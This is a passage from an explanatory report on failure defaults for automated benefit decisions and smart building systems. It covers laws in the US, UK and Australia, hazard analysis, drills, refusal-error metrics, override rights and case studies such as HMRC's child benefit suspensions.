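A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies, such as a model whose output is a main basis for deciding whether someone gets a benefit. Where practicable, agencies must give these systems "an appropriate fail-safe" that minimises the risk of significant harm. This comes closer than the European wording to specifying which way a system should fail, because an agency has to consider the harm its fail-safe could do. But the agency still decides whether a missed rent payment is worse than an improper payment. People affected should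 also be able to get a timely human review, though the memorandum doesn't require benefits to continue during it. The memorandum binds federal agencies, but the states run Medicaid and food benefits.

Britain relaxed its restrictions on automated decisions in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations may now make most significant decisions entirely by computer, although stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let the person respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. All of this can happen after a person's payments have stopped, so the law doesn't settle whether payments should continue or stop when a system fails.

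The British safeguards apply only to decisions made with "no meaningful human involvement". If the HMRC staff who suspended child benefit counted as meaningfully involved, the safeguards would not have covered families who lost payments they were entitled to.

Australian social security law lets officials use computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the officials' own. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their programs make or help to make. This may help people learn that a program was involved, but it does not change what the program does when a record is missing. Australian officials may continue some payments during a review, whereas the American rules require it.

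### Should the law choose the direction?

One argument for leaving the choice to operators is that no single direction of failure suits all equipment. The right direction differs between a boiler's gas valve and its thermostat, and between a private front door and a shared entrance. ETSI's standard alone covers products from watches to washing machines. A law that required every device to fail open would be dangerous in a kitchen with an unlit gas hob. Operators also learn about new faults long before a legislature can amend a rule.

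The case against letting operators such as benefits offices and landlords choose how their systems fail is that they often don't bear the harm of a false denial. Competition does little to correct this, because buyers can't easily see how a thermostat will behave when its server goes down, and tenants and claimants can't choose another supplier. A duty merely to consider failure is also hard to enforce, because an operator that considered the question and chose badly has still complied.

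Components vary, which is a reason not to prescribe how each one fails, but the law can still require a particular result for the person. Building codes, for example, require that people can get out of a home without a key, and let the builder choose the lock. Germany guarantees a heat pump a minimum amount of power whether the signal to limit its power arrives through a digital link or a simple relay.

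Legislators could extend this approach to other necessities where a false denial is nearly always the worse error. A heating rule could require that the loss of a remote connection alone never lets a home fall below a set temperature. The manufacturer could comply with a local schedule, a second thermostat or some other design. A benefits rule could forbid an office to stop an existing payment solely because its own records are unavailable. Black's warning about stricter checks on new applicants would still apply, so the rule would also need a deadline for deciding new claims. A safety device could still shut off a faulty boiler, and an office could still end a payment once it had evidence that the person was no longer entitled.

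## How can a default be specified, tested and audited?

An inspector can enforce a minimum temperature during an outage only if the operator has written down what its equipment will do. The inspector could use a thermometer to check a default such as "With the network down for 24 hours and −5°C outside, every occupied flat stays at 18°C or above." "We will maintain heating where possible" is unenforceable because no outcome would break it.

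For each kind of failure, the operator should write down what access people keep, including any floor or grace period. It should also record who can override the system, how people find out about the failure and how they get full access back.

In an invented block of 60 flats, the shared entrance has a magnetic lock, and each flat door has a battery-powered deadbolt that also takes a metal key. One boiler heats the block, and the landlord can change the thermostats over the internet. Each flat has a prepaid electricity meter, while the boiler and the lobby run on the landlord's supply.

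| Failure | Entry | Heating | Prepaid power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | The entrance unlocks; flat doors stay locked and open with a metal key | The boiler stops; a generator keeps the lobby at 18°C | Off until the power cut ends |
| Lost network | Locks accept the codes stored in them | Thermostats follow their own schedules, with a floor of 18°C | No cut-offs for 7 days; meters record the debt |
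| Missing record, such as a lease renewal or a payment | Codes work for 30 more days | No change | Full power for 30 days, then a floor of 1,000 watts |
| Conflicting records, such as a tenant listed as both living there and moved out | Codes work until someone has visited the flat | No change until the visit | Full power until the visit |
| Late human review | Codes work until the reviewer decides | No change until the reviewer decides | Full power until the reviewer decides |
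| Suspected attack | Remote unlocking and newly added codes stop working; older codes and metal keys still work | Thermostats ignore remote commands, with a floor of 18°C | Meters ignore remote commands and cut nobody off for 7 days |

The second half of the specification covers people more than equipment.

| Failure | Who can override | How residents find out | How full access returns |
|---|---|---|---|
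| Power cut | Residents, with keys; the caretaker can start the generator by hand | Text message and a battery-lit sign in the lobby | By itself |
| Lost network | Residents, with a key or the thermostat's dial | Message on the thermostat and the meter | By itself; residents repay any debt in instalments |
| Missing record | The caretaker, at any hour, for 72 hours at a time | Text and letter on day 1, a knock on the door by day 20 | Staff add the record; the tenant does not reapply |
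| Conflicting records | The caretaker, as above | A visitor shows the tenant both records | Staff correct the wrong record |
| Late human review | A duty manager | Weekly text with the expected date | The reviewer decides in the tenant's favour |
| Suspected attack | The caretaker, on site only | Paper notices and a knock on each door, since the attacker may control the messages | The caretaker checks locks and meters against a printed list, then reconnects them |

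Two of these failures can happen together. A burglar who cuts the building's power unlocks the entrance, even though the default for a suspected attack is to keep it locked. The flat doors stay locked, so the landlord might accept this, but should write down that decision too.

### Hazard analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through the equipment part by part. The landlord's engineer would:

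1. List every component, such as the locks, the router, the thermostats, the boiler's pump and the meters.
2. Write down each way the component can fail. A thermostat can go dead, stick or misread the temperature.
3. Trace the effect of each failure as far as the resident.
4. Score its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect, each from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores.
5. Change the design where the product is high, then score it again.

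A flat battery in a door lock might score 6 for severity, 7 for frequency and 2 for difficulty of detection, giving 6 × 7 × 2 = 84, because it is common but the lock gives a warning. A thermostat that reads four degrees too high might score 8 × 3 × 9 = 216. It is rarer, but an elderly resident could be cold for weeks before anybody noticed. These totals can mislead, because a deadly failure that is rare and obvious may get the same score as a trivial one that is common. The engineer should therefore look at every severe failure, whatever its total.

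FMEA is weaker at finding harm that occurs while every part is working. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with the losses the team wants to prevent, such as a resident dying of cold. The team then draws a diagram of which people and programs control what, and considers how each command could cause one of those losses. A command might be missing when needed, arrive when it shouldn't, come too early or too late, or last too long. Finally, the team works out how each of these problems could happen.

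Suppose the team considers the prepaid meter's command to cut off a flat and discovers that the flat's thermostat and radiator valve run on the same prepaid supply. When the credit runs out, the meter cuts the power, the thermostat goes dead and the valve closes. The flat loses its heating although the boiler is running and nothing has broken. The engineer could move the thermostats to the landlord's supply, or fit valves that open when they lose power.

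### Drills and awkward test cases

Both analyses depend on what the team knows about the building. A drill in which someone really cuts a link can reveal things nobody knew. For a lost network, it could go like this:

1. Choose a mild weekday, check on residents who use medical equipment, and post someone at the manual controls.
2. Unplug the router without telling the staff on call.
3. Have testers try every stored code, metal key, thermostat dial and typed top-up code, and compare the results with the table.
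4. Keep one empty flat disconnected for eight days, to see what its meter does when the seven-day grace period ends.
5. Reconnect the building and check that codes, credit and temperatures are right again.

The drill needs a rule for stopping, such as reconnecting at once if any occupied flat falls below 18°C, because drills can do harm. The 2013 outage that stopped food benefit cards from working in 17 US states began during a test of backup power. Once the daytime drill works, the landlord should repeat it at night, when the caretaker may not answer the phone.

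A benefits program can be tested with invented claimants who are entitled but have awkward records. The cases earlier in this report suggest several: a family that booked a flight and never boarded, a child whose parent hasn't returned a form, a cleaner without an employer, and two people whose files staff have merged. Before the test, someone who hasn't seen the program should write down the right outcome for each claimant. The set also needs people who aren't entitled, because otherwise a program that approved everybody would pass.

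The office should rerun the whole set of tests after every change and add a test for each real mistake. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a review of the Australian system that penalises job seekers, found lapses in this kind of retesting. The department had identified three flaws in the system. Two had gone undetected for over five years, and staff had introduced the third while trying to fix an earlier flaw. Together the three flaws affected at least 1,326 people.

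### Comparing the software with the law

Even a good set of test cases gives wrong results if its expected outcomes are out of date. The Australian software kept cancelling payments after parliament changed "must" to "may" in 2022. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the agencies' quality checks mostly tested whether individual decisions followed the existing rules. Both agencies assumed that the rules were lawful, so an unlawful cancellation looked correct to the people checking it.

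The Ombudsman's guidance is to start testing from the legislation, repeat the tests whenever anyone modifies the system, and keep monitoring it throughout its life. Testing only after modifications would not have caught this error, because the law had changed without any change to the software. The tests also have to be repeated whenever the law changes.

An office needs a register that links each rule in the program to a section of the law. Deloitte received documents that listed more than 370 rules in the Australian system but did not consistently link them to any legal basis. The documents mixed rules that determined whether people had met their obligations with rules that only kept the computer running. Staff had to reverse-engineer the system to find out how it had decided a particular case.

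For each rule, the register should list the section of the law and its date, where the code applies the rule, the test cases that cover it, and whether the law says "must" or "may". When a section changes, staff can look up every rule that depends on it. The program is wrong if the law says an official "may" cancel a payment but the program has no step where an official decides.

### Measuring wrongful refusals

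An auditor can measure false denials in two ways that are easy to confuse:

false denial rate = entitled people refused ÷ all entitled people who sought access

share of refusals that are wrong = entitled people refused ÷ all people refused

Suppose an office has 10,000 claimants, of whom 9,500 are entitled, and it refuses 600 people, including 200 who are entitled. The false denial rate is 200/9,500, or about 2%, but a third of the refusals are wrong. An office that publishes only its false denial rate can look very accurate even when its refusals are unreliable.

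Offices often use appeals in place of either measure. Suppose an office refuses 600 people, 200 of them wrongly. Of those 200, 20 appeal and 15 win. Another 10 people appeal and rightly lose. Successful appeals are then 2.5% of refusals (15/600), although 33% of refusals were wrong. The success rate among people who appealed is 50%, which is too high because people with a good case were more likely to appeal. Neither figure shows that 180 people who were entitled never appealed.

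A random sample of refusals does include such people. If reviewers in a large office examine 200 refusals and find 66 wrong, the true share is probably between about 27% and 40%. Reviewers should contact the people refused as well as read their files. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that Australian officials assessed 3,820 job seekers who had collected demerits and found that 51% could not meet the requirements in their job plans. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was information the person had not disclosed before.

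The United States already reviews refusals in its main food benefit, SNAP. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* puts the error rate for refusals, terminations and suspensions at 44.5% in the 2023 fiscal year, up from 23% in 2016. That rate includes cases in which the decision was right but the state sent a late or unclear notice. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases, which is the closest figure to a share of wrong refusals.

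Combined error rates differ widely between states. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* gives 2024 rates of 18.4% in Idaho and 82.3% in Georgia. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* sets a goal of 1% or lower and comes out monthly, so residents can see how far the state is from its goal.

Two more measures show what happens after a mistake:

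time to restoration = date access returned − date access ended

share restored without acting = people whose access the operator restored unprompted ÷ all people wrongly cut off

An auditor measuring how long people are cut off should include those who still are, counting their days so far. Leaving them out understates the average, and the error grows the longer they wait. The median and the slowest tenth of cases are more informative than the average alone.

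Time to restoration needs only two dates for each family, but the National Audit Office found that HMRC could not calculate it in the British child benefit case. The share of payments restored without the family acting is easier to work out. Of the 14,156 payments to families HMRC had confirmed or cleared by April 2026, it restored 5,327 (38%) automatically. The true share is probably somewhat lower, since some of those families may have phoned or sent documents before the automatic check reached them.

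### A right to override

Finding harm achieves little if nobody has the authority to stop the system causing it. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes giving that authority to people outside the operator as well as to its engineers. The method has three levels and covers buildings, electricity and traffic signals.

| Level | Who acts | When | Longest pause |
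|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty engineer | Immediate danger | 4 hours |
| 2 | Municipal controller | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service crosses its threshold | 72 hours |
| 3 | Civic board with community members | The harm is serious, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

One of these measures is a disparity ratio:

*D* = (harm to a protected group ÷ its normal use) ÷ (harm to everyone else ÷ their normal use)

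If customers with medical needs lose 12% of their normal electricity in a shortage and others lose 10%, *D* is 1.2, the suggested threshold. The other measures are the predicted rate of dangerous events, the minutes per day when a disabled person cannot use a service, and general service quality. Mushkani leaves the final thresholds to each city.

An override switches the system to a fallback that engineers have already tested. In a power shortage, cuts rotate between areas, but clinics and lifts keep their power. Occupied buildings stay between 20 and 24°C, and traffic signals give pedestrians time to cross in every cycle.

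Before launch, the operator runs the new controller in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions but they are not carried out. Residents' groups and staff also talk through emergencies, which is cheaper than a real drill but won't reveal a dead battery or a missing key. A worksheet records the thresholds, the test results and any dissent. A second worksheet, for use after an incident, records its causes and whether anyone has fixed them.

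In simulations, the fallbacks helped the protected groups with modest drawbacks. During a day's power shortage, customers with medical or accessibility needs lost 14 megawatt-hours instead of 50, but the total cut was the same, so other customers lost more. At a community centre, keeping the heating on for older visitors until they left at 10 p.m. used an extra 77 kilowatt-hours, about 1% of the building's energy use. The median pedestrian waited 56 seconds at the lights instead of 90, and the average vehicle was delayed 6 seconds longer.

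All the data are synthetic. The ordinary power controller used for comparison disadvantaged the protected customers, which makes the improvement look large. The simulations also test the fallbacks more than the right to override. They can't show whether a civic board would meet in time or whether people would use overrides strategically.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that if the fallback keeps *D* at or below 1.2 at every moment, *D* for the whole period will also be at most 1.2. This holds if the two groups' electricity use rises and falls together, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose a fallback cuts everyone's supply by half for one evening hour and makes no other cuts that day. The protected group uses 90 of its 100 daily units in that hour, and the others use 10 of their 100. The protected group loses 45 units and the others lose 5, so *D* for the day is 9, although it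 was 1 throughout the cut. An operator should therefore calculate *D* for the whole period as well as moment by moment.

The time limits on overrides also need care in homes. In the invented block, a caretaker who used a four-hour override to stop a wrongful cut-off at 6 p.m. would only postpone it until 10 p.m. If an override expires before anyone has reviewed the case, the household should keep its supply. Under the proposed standard, a resident can request a pause but can't order one, so the standard doesn't replace a metal key or a dial on the wall.

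### Changes that nobody reviewed

Staff at a workshop in May 2025 decided that HMRC would check parents' employment only after stopping their child benefit. According to the National Audit Office, they felt empowered to make the change themselves. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk. A cross-government board approved the wider rollout that summer based on the pilot. HMRC did not tell the board that the process had changed, because HMRC regarded the change as an internal matter.

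Moving one check reversed the default for thousands of families, though the change probably looked like a staffing decision. A written specification makes such a change visible, because nobody can move the check without editing the table entry "payments continue until staff have checked employment records". The operator can then require a named owner to sign every edit and repeat the tests before it takes effect.

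HMRC also watched complaints and compensation, which were poor measures for detecting the problem. Complaints about child benefit checks stayed flat, and few families received compensation. Phone calls were a better signal, rising from 8% of open enquiries in the week of 22 September to 13% the week after, but HMRC recognised only in mid-October that it needed to act. A rule to stop when calls passed 10% would have prevented about 14,200 of the 23,794 suspensions. HMRC had not set any threshold, though 10% is easy to choose in hindsight.

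In April 2021, Australia's employment department circulated a draft law that removed the word "must". The agency that pays job seekers asked what the removal would mean and said it was "critically important" to discuss this. After a meeting, the department wrote that it expected no changes to the process, and the agency raised no further concerns. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department's policy team thought the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood the law they had drafted.

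Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost ten months to pause the cancellations, partly because it was waiting for final legal advice. The specification should therefore state what the system does by default when the law is in doubt. If the 964 affected people were spread evenly over the period, about 350 lost their payments during those ten months. The department has since repaid an average of about A$1,450 per person. At that rate, continuing to pay the 350 would have cost about A$500,000, even if every cancellation had been lawful.

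### Who should audit, and what should they publish?

The operator's staff can run drills and test cases, but someone else should draw the random sample of refusals and report the results. For a public benefit, that could be a national auditor or an ombudsman with the power to see files. For a landlord, a housing inspector could do the same, with a tenants' representative present at the drills. Outside auditors also make mistakes. Deloitte had to reissue its Australian review to correct faulty citations and errors in its summary of a court case, though it said its findings were unaffected.

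Operators should publish the table of defaults, every change to it, the results of drills and the measures above. Where they have no data, they should say so. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the Australian department gave employment service providers a "moderate" rating on criteria for which it had too little information. The Ombudsman recommended publishing "not assessed" instead.

Reviewing a sample of 200 refusals at two hours each takes 400 hours, or about a quarter of one employee's year. Repairing a system can cost far more. The Point (2026) reports that Australia has budgeted A$44 million to fix known problems in its job seeker system, largely to pay for human decision-makers. That is about A$67 for each of its roughly 650,000 job seekers.

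Caution also delays savings. HMRC restarted its checks at 50 new cases a week, with a separate team reviewing every one. At that rate, it would have needed nine years to open as many enquiries as it did in the autumn of 2025. HMRC doubled the weekly number in April and has since told Parliament that the checks have moved to a controlled routine process.

Defaults can be published despite the usual objection that abusers will read them. A tenant who unplugs the meter's aerial to avoid a cut-off delays payment by only a week, which at 25p an hour comes to £42. A burglar can already learn from a lock catalogue that magnetic locks release in a power cut. Saltzer and Schroeder's eight security principles include "open design", the idea that a system's safety should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works.

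Some details should stay secret. A fraudster who knew the payment amount that triggers a check could stay just below it, and publishing a list of flats with oxygen machines would invade residents' privacy. The operator can withhold these details from the public and show them to the auditor. Claimants still need to know that their payments will continue during a check, because someone who believes the money has stopped may take out an expensive loan.
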